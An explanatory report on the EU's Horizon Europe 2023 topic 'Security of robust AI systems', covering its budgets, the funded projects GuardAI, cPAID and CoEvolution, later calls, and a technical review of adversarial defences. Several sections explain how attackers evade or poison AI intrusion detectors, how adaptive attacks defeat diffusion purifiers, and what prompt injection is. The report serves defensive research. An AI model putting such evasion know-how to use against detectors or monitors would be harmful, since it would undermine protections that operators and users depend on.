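# The Horizon Europe 2023–2024 cybersecurity calls and their topic "Security of robust AI systems"

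## The call, its conditions and the three projects it funded

Horizon Europe is the European Union's research and innovation funding programme for 2021 to 2027, with a budget of about EUR 95.5 billion. Much of that money goes to universities, companies and public bodies as competitive grants. One competition, "Security of robust AI systems" (HORIZON-CL3-2023-CS-01-03), closed in November 2023 and concerned how to keep machine-learning systems working when someone is trying to make them fail. The three winning projects, GuardAI, cPAID and CoEvolution, run until autumn 2027.

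### From a seven-year programme to a single grant

NCC-DE's *Topic Booklet* (2026), a guide from Germany's national coordination centre for cybersecurity, sets out Horizon Europe's three pillars and their budgets. The first pillar funds open-ended science, and the third funds bringing inventions to market. The second and largest, at about EUR 53.5 billion, covers "global challenges" and industrial competitiveness through six thematic clusters. Cybersecurity sits mainly in Cluster 3, Civil Security for Society, alongside policing, border management and disaster response. Cluster 3 has EUR 1.6 billion for the programme's seven years.

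The European Commission spends a cluster's money through work programmes, which are published plans of what a part of Horizon Europe will fund over a set period, with budgets and conditions. Within a work programme, a destination groups the calls that serve one stated policy impact. A call is a bidding round, and a topic is the smallest unit applicants can bid for, with its own text, budget and code. The AI topic's code contains CL3 for the cluster, 2023 for the year, CS-01 for the cybersecurity call and 03 for the third topic in that call. Organisations form a consortium and submit a proposal under one topic. Evaluators score the proposals, the Commission funds the best ones as far as the budget allows, and the winners sign a grant agreement.

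Each topic also has a type of action, which determines how much of the cost the EU covers. A research and innovation action (RIA) pays for producing new knowledge or testing a new technology, and the EU covers 100 per cent of eligible costs. An innovation action (IA) pays for work closer to the market, and the EU covers 60 or 70 per cent of eligible costs for companies and the full amount only for non-profit bodies. Both types need at least three partners from three different member states or associated countries (non-members that have joined the programme), and at least one partner must come from a member state. Indirect costs, such as offices and administration, are added at a flat 25 per cent of direct costs.

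### The budget, before and after the amendments

The European Commission adopted its *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2023-2024 6. Civil Security for Society* (2022) on 6 December 2022. The programme's cybersecurity destination, Increased Cybersecurity, had EUR 50.7 million for three topics in 2023 and EUR 50.9 million for two topics in 2024.

The Commission changed those sums less than four months later, when it amended the programme on 31 March 2023. Agence Europe reported an extra EUR 50 million for civil security research. *Updated 2023-24 Work Programme for Cluster 3 Published*, a notice from the UK Research Office (UKRO), put the cluster's new two-year total at EUR 382.89 million and the gain at at least 12 additional projects. The five cybersecurity topics received EUR 17.5 million of the increase.

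| Topic | Type | Adopted Dec 2022 (EUR million) | After March 2023 (EUR million) | Expected grant per project (EUR million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: Secure computing continuum (connected devices, edge, cloud) | IA | 23.0 | 28.0 | 4–6 |
| 2023: Privacy-preserving and identity technologies | IA | 15.7 | 15.7 | 2–4 |
| 2023: Security of robust AI systems | RIA | 12.0 | 15.0 | 4–6 |
| 2024: Security in software and hardware development | IA | 32.0 | 37.0 | 4–6 |
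| 2024: Post-quantum cryptography transition | RIA | 18.9 | 23.4 | 4–6 |
| Total | | 101.6 | 119.1 | |

A February 2023 draft of the amendment, the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2023-2024 Civil Security for Society* (2023), already included the higher figures. Business Finland's *Horizon Europe Civil Security (Cluster 3)*, a call list from the Finnish funding agency, has the same five budgets. ASSETs+'s *Security of robust AI systems*, a notice to prospective applicants, also lists a budget of EUR 15 million for the AI topic. The EUR 12 million in the original December 2022 programme is therefore out of date.

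NCC-DE also uses the amended EUR 119.1 million for cybersecurity, but lists it alongside a cluster total of EUR 332.89 million, which predates the amendment. Cybersecurity's share of the cluster is about 31 per cent of the amended total, rather than the 36 per cent these two figures give.

A second, far larger amendment followed in April 2024. It added nearly EUR 1.4 billion to the 2024 budget across Horizon Europe, according to UKRO's *Horizon Europe 2023-24 Work Programme Update*. It seems not to have changed the cybersecurity budget, since NCC-DE's booklet lists the two 2024 topics at EUR 37.0 million and EUR 23.4 million, the same amounts as after the first amendment.

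### What the Commission asked for

The AI topic opened on 29 June 2023 and closed on 23 November 2023 at 17:00 Brussels time. It was a Research and Innovation Action (RIA), while the other two topics that year were Innovation Actions (IAs), which suggests that the Commission still saw AI security as a research problem rather than a matter of deploying known solutions. The Commission expected to fund two projects with EUR 4 million to EUR 6 million each, though applicants could request more or less. After the amendment, Business Finland listed the expected number of projects as two to four.

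Few other conditions applied. Legal entities from anywhere in the world could take part, whereas the 2024 topic on post-quantum cryptography admitted only those from EU, associated and OECD countries. Bidders for the AI topic did not have to include set numbers of police forces, border guards or infrastructure operators, as consortia in other parts of Cluster 3 did. Projects across the whole destination had to complement the work of the European Defence Fund without overlapping with it, and to keep to civilian applications, which somewhat constrains research on the security of drones.

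The topic's own text fills less than a page. It has two parts, a list of expected outcomes and a description of scope, and projects had to contribute to "some or all" of the outcomes. There are two:

- a security-by-design concept, meaning protection that engineers build in from the first design decisions, together with resilience to adversarial attacks, which are deliberate manipulations of a model's inputs or training meant to make it fail;
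- context awareness in machine learning, to make systems more resilient. A context-aware system checks a model's judgement against information beyond the single input, for example from other sensors.

In the scope, also published on CORDIS as *Security of robust AI systems*, the Commission observed that large amounts of data and growing computing capacity had made powerful AI applications possible, especially in machine learning and deep learning. It raised concerns about the security and robustness of the algorithms and named two risks, adversarial machine learning and data poisoning, the second being the corruption of training data so that a model learns something wrong. It extended the concern to AI "at the edge", which runs with limited computing power on the device where the data arise, such as a car or a drone. It therefore concluded that the EU should promote "security-compliant" algorithms,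 possibly with certification schemes in the future. Applicants also had to show that they knew the EU's approach to AI, including the AI Act, then still a proposal. A closing line, which appears in all five cybersecurity topics, encouraged them to analyse regulatory barriers where relevant.

The Commission left out much that an engineer would want. It set no required level of robustness and no benchmark for measuring it. It did not define "context awareness" or "security-compliant", and it chose no sector. It did not require a trial outside the laboratory, although applicants under the neighbouring privacy topic had to pilot their solutions in realistic data infrastructures. The wording on certification is hedged with both "possible" and "in the future". The consortia were therefore free to choose their own problems, which is reasonable for research, but they also had to decide what would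 count as success, and the results of different projects are hard to compare.

### The competition

For the 2023 cybersecurity call as a whole, NCC-DE's *Report on Publication of Statistics on Closed Calls for Proposals* (2025) gives 157 proposals and a success rate of 8.3 per cent, which implies 13 funded projects. Business Finland's table of success rates (2026) gives similar figures, with 158 eligible proposals, 12 funded projects and a rate of 8 per cent.

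The success rate had been higher in earlier years, at 14.3 per cent in 2021 and 11.8 per cent in 2022. Budgets stayed roughly level while the number of proposals climbed from 105 to 157. More proposals failed for lack of money than for lack of quality. Across the four calls from 2021 to 2024, evaluators judged 357 of 531 proposals good enough to fund, and the Commission had money for 54.

These rates are a weak guide to the AI topic alone, because they vary widely between topics. The 2024 software and hardware topic drew 102 proposals for six grants, while one 2022 topic drew eight proposals for two grants.

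### GuardAI, cPAID and CoEvolution

GuardAI is a project on edge AI coordinated from Nicosia, Cyprus. Its entry in CORDIS, the Commission's database of EU-funded research, lists three application areas: drones, connected and autonomous vehicles, and the computing equipment at the edge of communication networks. In all three, a model has to make decisions in real time, often with sensitive data, and a wrong decision can cause physical harm. The consortium wants to develop algorithms that withstand attacks in these conditions and use information about their surroundings. It also plans standardised evaluation criteria as a step towards certification.

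cPAID, short for Cloud-based Platform-agnostic Adversarial AI Defence, is broader. The aim in CORDIS's *Cloud-based, platform-agnostic defence framework for AI applications* is a cloud-based framework that protects all of an organisation's AI operations, whatever platform they run on. It covers poisoning as well as evasion, in which an attacker alters an input after training so that the model misjudges it. The list of intended methods is long, running from adversarial training (training a model on attacks so that it learns to withstand them) to explainable AI, generative AI and threat intelligence.

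The coordinator is Unisystems Luxembourg, an IT company. *Cloud-based, Platform-agnostic adversarial AI Defence framework*, a project page of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), lists 17 partner organisations from 13 countries, including the telecoms companies Orange Polska and Telefónica, the university hospital of Heraklion and the Norwegian technical university NTNU. Eight of the partners are small or medium-sized firms. The consortium will test the framework in five real-world scenarios and judge each from a technical, economic and social point of view. One example on the page is the autonomous ship, whose sensors use AI to read conditions and adjust course. VUB is the ethics manager and has EUR 260,500 of the budget.

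CoEvolution, whose coordinator is in Athens, addresses the AI supply chain, in which one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third builds it into a product. The third company may therefore know little about what the first did. CORDIS's *Trusted framework for AI risk assessment* proposes an AI model bill of materials (AIMBOM), a structured record of a model's components and their origins. The consortium plans to build on this record with a hub where users can assess a model's security, trustworthiness and robustness, and with open-source datasets and models. Unlike GuardAI, which focuses on drones and vehicles, CoEvolution has no specific application area.

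The three projects therefore work at different points: the device, the organisation that runs the AI, and the chain of suppliers behind it. All three descriptions mention context awareness, probably because applicants closely follow a topic's text when writing proposals.

### The money, and whether there is a fourth project

cPAID's budget is EUR 5,514,912.50. Because the EU pays the full eligible cost of an RIA, a project's budget and its EU contribution should be close to the same number. CoEvolution's budget is about EUR 6.00 million, going by partners' own figures. Together the two come to roughly EUR 11.5 million, which would have used up nearly all of the original EUR 12 million. The third project owes its existence to the later increase.

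Even the increased budget of EUR 15 million may not have covered all three projects. cPAID and CoEvolution leave about EUR 3.5 million of it for GuardAI, and the Commission expected each project to need EUR 4 million to EUR 6 million. A grant in that range would bring the total to between EUR 15.5 million and EUR 17.5 million. An overrun of that size is plausible because, according to NCC-DE, the Commission approved EUR 63.6 million for the 2023 call as a whole, EUR 4.9 million above budget.

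The same arithmetic suggests that there was no fourth project, though Business Finland's range of two to four would have allowed one. A fourth grant of even EUR 4 million would have brought the topic's total to at least EUR 19.5 million and accounted for nearly all of the call's overrun. A fourth project is still possible because the Commission can move money between topics, but there is no evidence of one.

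These grants are ordinary for the programme. The average RIA in the cybersecurity calls of 2021 to 2024 received EUR 4.9 million, had 13 partners and lasted 36 months. cPAID has slightly more funding and slightly more partners, and the same duration.

### From first draft to final report

An early draft of the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2023-2024 Civil Security for Society* (2022) is dated 31 January 2022. The Commission adopted the programme that December, and the call opened almost seven months later. Applicants had just under five months to write their proposals. The evaluation results date from the end of February 2024, and cPAID started on 1 October 2024, more than ten months after the deadline and 32 months after the draft. It ends on 30 September 2027, five years and eight months after the draft.

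This is slow for any branch of computing, and AI changed considerably in the meantime. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Commission adopted the text, and the topic does not mention language models or the attacks specific to them. The AI Act was still a proposal when the consortia applied, but it was in force by the time cPAID began. The topic is vague enough that it does not tie projects to the models of 2022, and the cPAID consortium could include generative AI among its methods. But the consortia fixed their work plans in November 2023, almost four years before the last results are due.

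The Commission opened a successor topic, SecureAI, before those results were available. It was open from 3 March to 15 September 2026, with EUR 21.2 million for four or five projects, according to RVO's *Enhancing the Security, Privacy and Robustness of AI Models and Systems*, a notice from the Dutch enterprise agency. The topic covers much of the same ground, including adversarial attacks and data poisoning. The German notice, NKCS's *Verbesserung der Sicherheit, Privatsphäre und Robustheit von KI-Modellen und -Systemen* (2025), classes it as an innovation action and says it bars organisations controlled by countries outside the EU and its associates. This work is nearer the market, and the research meant to prepare for it still had a year to run, so bidders could build only on interim findings.

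## Protecting AI systems and using AI for cyber defence

Horizon Europe funds two kinds of research on AI and cybersecurity. The first protects AI systems from attack, such as an attempt to make a drone's vision model overlook a person. The second uses AI to defend other systems, for example by monitoring network traffic and raising an alarm at signs of a break-in. The topic "Security of robust AI systems" is about protecting AI, but an early draft of it was mostly about using AI for defence.

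### What a project defends, and with what

In a project that protects AI, the asset is a machine-learning system, and the attacker wants it to give wrong answers or reveal its data. The defence need not involve AI. For example, a company can protect a model by checking the digital signatures on its training files. In a project that uses AI for cyber defence, a model helps to find, predict or respond to attacks on any asset, usually a network or software. A project can do both by using AI to defend an AI system.

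An AI intrusion detector is both a defence tool and a system that needs protection, because an attacker can reach the network by fooling the model. Suppose an operator trains a model on examples of normal and hostile traffic, and the model learns that hostile connections tend to send many small packets in quick succession. An attacker who guesses this can send fewer, larger packets more slowly until the model classes the connection as normal (evasion). If the operator keeps retraining the model on live traffic, the attacker can also introduce hostile patterns gradually until the model treats them as normal (data poisoning).

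An AI-based attack detector is both a defence tool and an AI system that needs protection, so there is little point in forcing it into one category. It needs evidence of how well it detects attacks and how well it withstands attempts to evade it. For example, a detector might catch 98 of 100 recorded attacks, but only 40 once the attackers have adapted them to the model. It would be a good tool but a poorly protected AI system, and reporting only the first figure would hide this weakness.

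### GuardAI's 5G intrusion detector

GuardAI is building a detector of this kind for 5G mobile networks. *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems (GuardAI)* (Savva, Demirel and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan that starts from two existing tools, an attack generator and an AI intrusion detection system, which researchers had already tested in real 5G environments.

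The work has three phases:

1. The generator simulates attacks on a 5G network, such as denial of service (flooding a service until it stops responding) and attacks on communication protocols. This produces traffic data in which every attack carries a label.
2. The team trains deep-learning models on the data and runs them in a 5G testbed, where they classify live traffic.
3. Alerts from the models set off automatic countermeasures to keep the network running, while a dashboard shows the anomalies to human operators.

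The team plans to measure detection accuracy and false alarms, the delay between an attack and its detection, the response time of the countermeasures, and "system robustness under adversarial stress". Only the last of these concerns protecting the detector itself, since the others measure how well it works as a tool.

The published plan is also much more specific about the detector than about how to protect it. Denial of service is an attack on the network, and a detector can perform well against it even if nobody has tried to fool its model. Savva and colleagues do not specify which attacks on the detector they will try, or how much the attacker will know about the model. They have no results for the 5G detector yet. Their early results for other parts of GuardAI come mostly from images, laser scans and vehicle positioning, and none from network traffic.

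This gap is more serious because the countermeasures are automatic. An attacker who can provoke false alarms might make the network cut off legitimate users, causing a denial of service. A false-alarm rate measured on ordinary traffic would not reveal that weakness.

### How the topic changed during 2022

The European Commission's draft of January 2022 already had the topic's final title and its two expected outcomes, but its scope was very different from the one the Commission adopted that December. A disclaimer describes the draft as the preliminary views of Commission staff, for discussion with member states, so it has limited authority. The table compares the two versions, along with two neighbouring topics that mention AI for defence.

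| | January 2022 draft | Adopted text, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| **AI topic** | | |
| Expected outcomes | Security by design and resilience to adversarial attacks; context awareness | The same |
| Defensive uses of AI in the scope | Threat detection, prediction and response; countering digital fakes; system monitoring and anomaly detection | None |
| Algorithms that raise concern | Those in cybersecurity applications | AI algorithms in general, including at the edge |
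| Attacks named in the scope | None | Adversarial machine learning; data poisoning |
| Aim | Only "certified, fair, and security-compliant" algorithms in cybersecurity | "Security-compliant" algorithms, with certification possible later |
| **Neighbouring topics** | | |
| 2023 computing continuum | No mention of AI | AI tools for threat intelligence |
| 2024 software and hardware | Predictive security, anomaly and intrusion detection, health checks; detection of fakes | The same, without detection of fakes |

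The January draft's expected outcomes were about protecting AI, but most of its scope was about using AI for defence. Applicants could reasonably have read it as a call for better threat detectors, as long as the detectors were themselves secure. In the adopted text, the scope matches the outcomes. The Commission gave no reason for the change in either version.

The new scope affected who could apply. GuardAI's 5G detector would have fitted either version, but its work on drones and vehicles would have fitted the January scope poorly because a drone's vision model is not a cybersecurity application.

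The Commission also relaxed its requirements between January and December. It had first wanted cybersecurity to use only certified algorithms, but later treated certification as just a future possibility, and it dropped the requirement of fairness. The draft had not explained what fairness would mean for a threat detector, though an unfair one might wrongly block users from some countries more often than others.

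### Where AI for cyber defence went

The Commission continued to fund AI for cyber defence through the two neighbouring topics. It added "AI-based automation tools for cyber threat intelligence" to the 2023 topic on the computing continuum, the chain from connected devices through edge computers to the cloud. Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they exploit. Much of it arrives in more reports and online posts than analysts can easily read.

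In the 2024 topic on software and hardware, the Commission kept an outcome on AI-based security services, including anomaly and intrusion detection. An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, so it can catch previously unseen attacks but also flags harmless new activity. The January draft of this topic had repeated the AI topic's demand for certified and fair algorithms almost word for word, and the Commission removed the demand from both topics. Detection of fakes disappeared from all the cybersecurity topics.

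Both topics had far larger budgets than the AI topic, but those budgets are a poor measure of how much the Commission spent on AI for defence. AI tools were one of eight expected outcomes in the 2023 topic and one of five in the 2024 topic. As in the AI topic, applicants did not have to address every outcome, so a project could win a grant without using AI.

MEDIATE, coordinated from Chania, Greece, combines zero trust with federated learning. CORDIS's *Zero trust-based architecture and federated learning enhance computing security* places the project in the 2023 call, and the description closely follows the computing-continuum topic. Under zero trust, no user or device gets access merely because it is already inside the network. In federated learning, each participant trains a model on its own data and shares only the resulting updates, which a coordinator merges into a common model. The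 consortium plans to run security checks in this way on devices, at the edge and in the cloud, with AI threat-intelligence tools to support decisions. Alke', a vehicle maker and project partner, describes test scenarios that include an attack on the parcel lockers aboard mobile delivery hubs.

In federated learning, a single compromised device can send corrupted updates and damage the shared model. OPTIMA, an EU project outside these two topics, worked on both this problem and threat intelligence. According to CORDIS, its researchers built OSTIS, a system that gathers threat data from selected online sources and uses language models to sort it by domain. They also built three tools, DLShield, SecDefender and LFGuard, to detect poor or poisoned models in federated learning.

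OSTIS reached an F1 score of 0.93 at the sorting task. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of the system's positive answers that are right, with recall *R*, the share of the true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

OSTIS's score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, is good evidence that it works as a tool, but does not show what would happen if attackers planted misleading reports in the sources it collects.

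INTACT, an innovation action with a coordinator in Kerry, Ireland, uses digital twins, which are virtual copies of real systems. According to its CORDIS entry, threat-intelligence tools will attack the copy, find its weak points and recommend protective measures within user-set limits on energy and computing power, while the real system keeps running undisturbed. The consortium plans demonstrations in operational settings, including telecoms networks and nuclear infrastructure. MIRANDA, from the same 2023 call as MEDIATE, combines digital twins with automated detection and response and, according to the Austrian Institute of Technology, runs until August 2027.

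The descriptions of MEDIATE, INTACT and MIRANDA mostly set out plans. CyberNEMO, which works on the same chain of devices, edge and cloud, has published a study on using machine learning to detect network anomalies, listed in CORDIS's *End-to-end Cybersecurity to NEMO meta-OS*. Another strand of the project uses AI to help manage the risks of systems that themselves contain AI. DNV, the risk-management company taking part, calls this "AI monitors AI" on its page *Using AI in Risk Management for AI-Supported IoT-Edge-Cloud Environments*.

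SECASSURED, a three-year, EUR 6 million project, is a likely example from the 2024 topic. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, says the project's AI-based toolbox will continuously check the security of software during development and use.

### The 2025 and 2026 calls

Three large Horizon Europe projects on AI for cyber defence are due to start at the end of 2026. According to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they aim to develop AI that monitors systems, detects and responds to attacks, and helps systems repair themselves. These attacks include "adversarial AI attacks", which could mean attacks on AI or attacks that use it. The projects will also develop generative AI tools for monitoring, compliance and automated repair. They probably come from the 2025 programme, since the 2026 call closed only in mid-September and cPAID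 started more than ten months after its call deadline.

The 2026 successor to the AI topic, *Enhancing the Security, Privacy and Robustness of AI Models and Systems (SecureAI)*, is about protecting AI. Its budget of EUR 21.2 million is larger than the 2023 topic's, but the expected grants are smaller, at EUR 3 million to EUR 4 million each. The text is also much more detailed than its predecessor's. It newly covers backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and later sets off with a trigger. A model with a backdoor might read every road sign correctly except those with a certain sticker. To find manipulated training data, the Commission suggests anomaly detection, automatic validation and records of where the data came from. The January 2022 draft included anomaly detection as a way of using AI for defence, while SecureAI includes it as a way of protecting AI.

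The larger addition is "Private AI", the Commission's term for models that organisations can train and run without exposing sensitive data. It is intended for governments and companies, with models running on their own premises or in a regulated cloud. The suggested techniques include federated learning and homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to process data while they remain encrypted. In 2023 the Commission had put homomorphic encryption in a separate topic on privacy. SecureAI therefore covers two different problems, keeping a model's answers correct and keeping its data secret, and a project could make good progress on one without helping much with the other.

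Unlike the 2023 topic, SecureAI does not mention context awareness, security by design or certification, although projects must comply with the AI Act. Bidders could still use contextual information to detect attacks, but the Commission no longer made this a separate outcome.

### The Commission's action plan of July 2026

The European Commission adopted the action plan on 7 July 2026, while SecureAI was open to bids. The plan lists about EUR 200 million from Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe programme, up to the end of the current EU budget period, for AI-based cybersecurity technologies and "the cybersecurity of AI", without giving separate amounts.

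Most of the plan concerns a third subject, how Europe can use AI to keep up with attackers who also use it. The Commission argues that AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than defenders can repair them, even with AI's help. It therefore announced a "Grand Challenge", planned for the last quarter of 2026, to develop an AI system that helps security teams throughout the repair process.

The plan gives much less space to protecting AI itself. The Commission requires organisations to assess and reduce the risks of poisoning, adversarial attacks and prompt injection, in line with the AI Act. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. Neither the 2023 topic nor SecureAI mentions it by name, though SecureAI's reference to "new attack families" could include it. None of the plan's nine key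 actions is devoted to protecting AI from attack. The closest is guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which will cover integrating AI securely into cybersecurity operations and protecting against AI-powered threats.

The Commission also planned two facilities for testing AI. One is a platform, run by ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre, where operators of critical infrastructure will be able to try out AI on security tasks in simulated networks. The other will evaluate the risks of general-purpose models and the effectiveness of their safeguards, in support of the AI Act. The Commission keeps them separate because the work requires different skills and resources. It did not explicitly assign either facility to test whether an attacker can fool an AI intrusion detector.

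## Resilience to adversarial attacks and data poisoning

Data poisoning corrupts a model during training, while an evasion attack alters the input to a trained model.

Engineers usually measure resistance to evasion as robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that a model still classifies correctly. The figure means little unless the attack and the limit on how much the attacker may change the input are also stated, because a model can score 70 per cent against one attack and zero against another. Robustness is narrower than resilience, which Savva and colleagues define as the ability to recover. A drone whose vision model is not robust is still resilient if it detects the model's failure under attack and lands safely.

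### How small changes add up

Suppose a linear classifier detects pedestrians in images of 1,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get a score. A score above zero means "pedestrian", and one image scores +0.15.

The attacker changes each pixel by 0.02, lowering it if its weight is positive and raising it if its weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so 1,000 changes lower it by 0.2, from +0.15 to −0.05. The classifier then misses the pedestrian, although no pixel has changed by more than 2 per cent of its range.

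Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.006. A model can therefore cope well with a noisy camera and still fail against an attacker, and doing well on tests with random noise is weak evidence that it can resist adversarial attacks. The same reasoning roughly holds for small changes to the input of a deep network, although deep networks are not linear. The attacker then uses the gradient instead of the weights. The gradient measures how much each input value affects the model's error.

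### Adversarial training

The standard defence is to train the model on attacked inputs. Its goal is:

min over θ of E [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

- x is an input, such as an image, and y is its correct label.
- δ is the attacker's change, and ε is the most that any single value may change (0.02 in the example above).
- f(x + δ; θ) is the model's answer to the altered input, where θ stands for the model's parameters.
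- L is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse.
- "max" is the attacker's part, the search for the permitted change that does most damage.
- E is the average over the training examples.
- "min" is the developer's part, the search for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low.

For the linear classifier, the worst permitted change always lowers a pedestrian's score by 0.2. Adversarial training therefore favours weights that give pedestrians a score above 0.2, or smaller weights that reduce how far an attacker can lower the score.

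The defence takes a lot of computation because the developer has to run an attack on every training example repeatedly. Savva and colleagues note that its benefit drops significantly when engineers compress a model's parameters from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, a common way to fit models onto small devices. The formula also covers only changes within ε, so a model can withstand every change used in training and still fail against a different kind.

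cPAID's work in this area includes Ziras, Farao and colleagues (2025), in *From vulnerability to resilience*, an article in the journal *Array* that pairs adversarial training with real-time detection. The pairing makes sense because a detector can catch some of what the trained model misses. If the model withstands 70 of 100 attacks and the detector flags 20 of the other 30, only ten get through. But an attacker who knows about both will look for inputs that pass both, so the pair needs testing together.

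### GuardAI's purifier

GuardAI's main defence against evasion cleans the input without changing the classifier, so it works with existing classifiers. It uses a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic images. The defence first adds enough random noise to the image to obscure small manipulations but not the main shapes. The diffusion model then removes the noise in steps, and the classifier receives the result. This method does not require knowing the attack in advance, but it often takes hundreds of steps, which is too slow for a drone.

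Savva and colleagues replaced the usual sampling method, DDPM, with DDIM, which takes fewer, larger steps. They also trained a smaller network to imitate the large one (distillation) and then fine-tuned it. The result runs up to 60 times faster on graphics processors and on the Jetson Xavier NX, a small computer board for robots and drones. It is over 85 per cent smaller, and robust accuracy under what they call a strong adaptive attack rose from 55.7 to 74.3 per cent.

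The speed gain is credible because running a smaller network for fewer steps takes less computation, but it is only a relative figure. If the original took six seconds per image, the new version would take a tenth of a second, which is still too slow for ordinary video at 30 frames per second. *LightPure* (2024) had already achieved real-time purification on a similar small Jetson board.

The accuracy gain is much harder to assess because Savva and colleagues state neither the dataset nor the perturbation limit, so the 74.3 per cent cannot be compared with other work. GuardAI presented the purifier as ongoing research at a workshop in July 2025. It has since announced papers on uncertainty, laser scanning and intrusion detection on its news page, but no separate paper on purification (GuardAI, 2026).

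### Attacks adapted to the purifier

The main objection to results like this is that defences often fail once an attack is adapted to them. GuardAI's test used a partly adapted attack that combined two methods. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many runs, because the purifier's random noise makes every run different. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) replaces a defence that is hard to differentiate with a simple stand-in, often a function that returns the image unchanged.

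That assumption is reasonable for a blur filter or JPEG compression, but a diffusion purifier noticeably changes even clean images. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that this makes BPDA much less effective against it. GuardAI's attack is therefore a strong test of many defences but a weak test of diffusion purifiers.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, measured how much the choice of attack matters. They tested two established purifiers, DiffPure and GDMP, on 256 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They compared BPDA with the exact gradient through the whole purifier. They scored ten purified copies of each image by a majority rule, which counts the most common answer, and by a stricter rule that treats a single wrong answer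 as failure.

| Purifier and scoring rule | Robust accuracy with BPDA (%) | Robust accuracy with exact gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, majority | 72.3 | 39.5 |
| DiffPure, no errors allowed | 32.8 | 17.2 |
| GDMP, majority | 53.5 | 16.8 |
| GDMP, no errors allowed | 27.7 | 7.0 |

For the same purifier, robust accuracy ranges from 17 to 72 per cent depending on the attack and the scoring rule. Savva and colleagues report no test with exact gradients and do not specify their scoring rule, so their figure of 74.3 per cent could fall just as much.

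Kassis and colleagues also explain why purification fails. The diffusion model is a neural network, so an attacker with accurate gradients can steer it into producing a misleading image instead of pulling the image back towards natural ones, as proponents usually argue it will. The researchers then tried an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels and limits how visible the changes are to people rather than how large they are. Even under the majority rule, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 3 per cent or less. Adding an adversarially trained classifier did not help, and DiffPure's accuracy was then 0.78 per cent.

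Two 2024 papers had already raised similar doubts. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues pointed out that testing a single purified copy of an image does not account for an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly until one attempt works. According to *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, these purifiers resist attack mostly because their randomness hides the most effective direction of attack, and they remove little of the manipulation.

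### Why would a smaller purifier be more robust?

Savva and colleagues attribute the 18.6-point gain to efficiency, but shrinking a diffusion model should not by itself make it more robust. Mei, Dong and Xu, in *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness*, warn that simply cutting the model's size and number of steps can significantly harm image quality. Fewer steps do not seem to explain the gain either. In a comparison in *ADBM* (2024), robust accuracy with DDIM stayed between 41 and 42 per cent whether the purifier took 100 steps or one. DDPM reached 46 per cent with 100 steps, so switching to DDIM lowered robust accuracy by a few points.

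The fine-tuning is a more likely cause. If it included attacked images, the small model received a form of adversarial training that the large one did not. The larger purifier may also have blurred images so much that the classifier struggled even without an attack, but Savva and colleagues do not report accuracy on clean images. A third possibility is that the attack worked less well on the smaller model, which could be tested by using exact gradients on both. Computing these gradients usually takes too much memory because the calculation has to go back through every purification step. With a purifier that has few steps, the attack needs much less memory and less computation.

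Majority voting helps against ordinary attacks, as the table shows, though purifying ten copies could use up most of a 60-fold speed gain. *TARO* (2026) tested newer purifiers against DiffBreak's smooth attack. Two standard ones, including a one-step version, fell to 0.0 per cent, while TARO and another recent method, AAOpt, remained substantially more robust. This evidence is encouraging but early, because TARO's own designers ran the test and averaged over only 20 random runs, while Kassis and colleagues used 128 on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues still consider purification promising because it preserves accuracy on clean images better than earlier methods of this kind.

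Purification seems worth pursuing for GuardAI, but the 74.3 per cent figure is not yet good evidence that the method would protect a drone from a capable attacker.

### Recognising an unreliable answer

GuardAI is also working on models that detect when their own output is unreliable. This aim is closer to resilience than to robustness, because a model that cannot interpret an attacked image correctly only has to withhold its answer.

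Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025), in *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution*, start from evidential deep learning, in which a network gives an amount of evidence for each class instead of only a probability. With K classes, the uncertainty is

u = K / S

where S is the total evidence plus K. Suppose a model with ten classes finds 90 units of evidence for "ship" and none for anything else. S is then 100 and the uncertainty is 0.1. With no evidence at all, S is 10 and the uncertainty is 1.

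An evidential model needs only one pass through the network, which suits small devices, but an attacker can make it produce plenty of evidence for a wrong answer. Barker and colleagues therefore show the model several versions of the same input, with changes that should not affect the label. They measure how much the evidence for each class varies between versions and how often the model strongly supports two classes at once. If the conflict is high, the method reduces the evidence. Cutting the ship's 90 units of evidence to 10 would raise the uncertainty to 0.5, and the system could then refuse to answer. The method works on an evidential model that has already been trained.

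The main measure is coverage, the share of inputs that the model answers. Across several datasets and attacks, the method cut coverage of attacked inputs by up to about 90 per cent and of unfamiliar inputs by up to about 55 per cent, with little loss on ordinary ones. *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2026), the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives the same figures.

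In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) argue that evidential deep learning models measure uncertainty poorly even when they perform well in practice, and that they work more like detectors of unfamiliar inputs. This matters less if GuardAI only needs an alarm than it would if a drone treated an uncertainty of 0.1 as a 10% chance of error.

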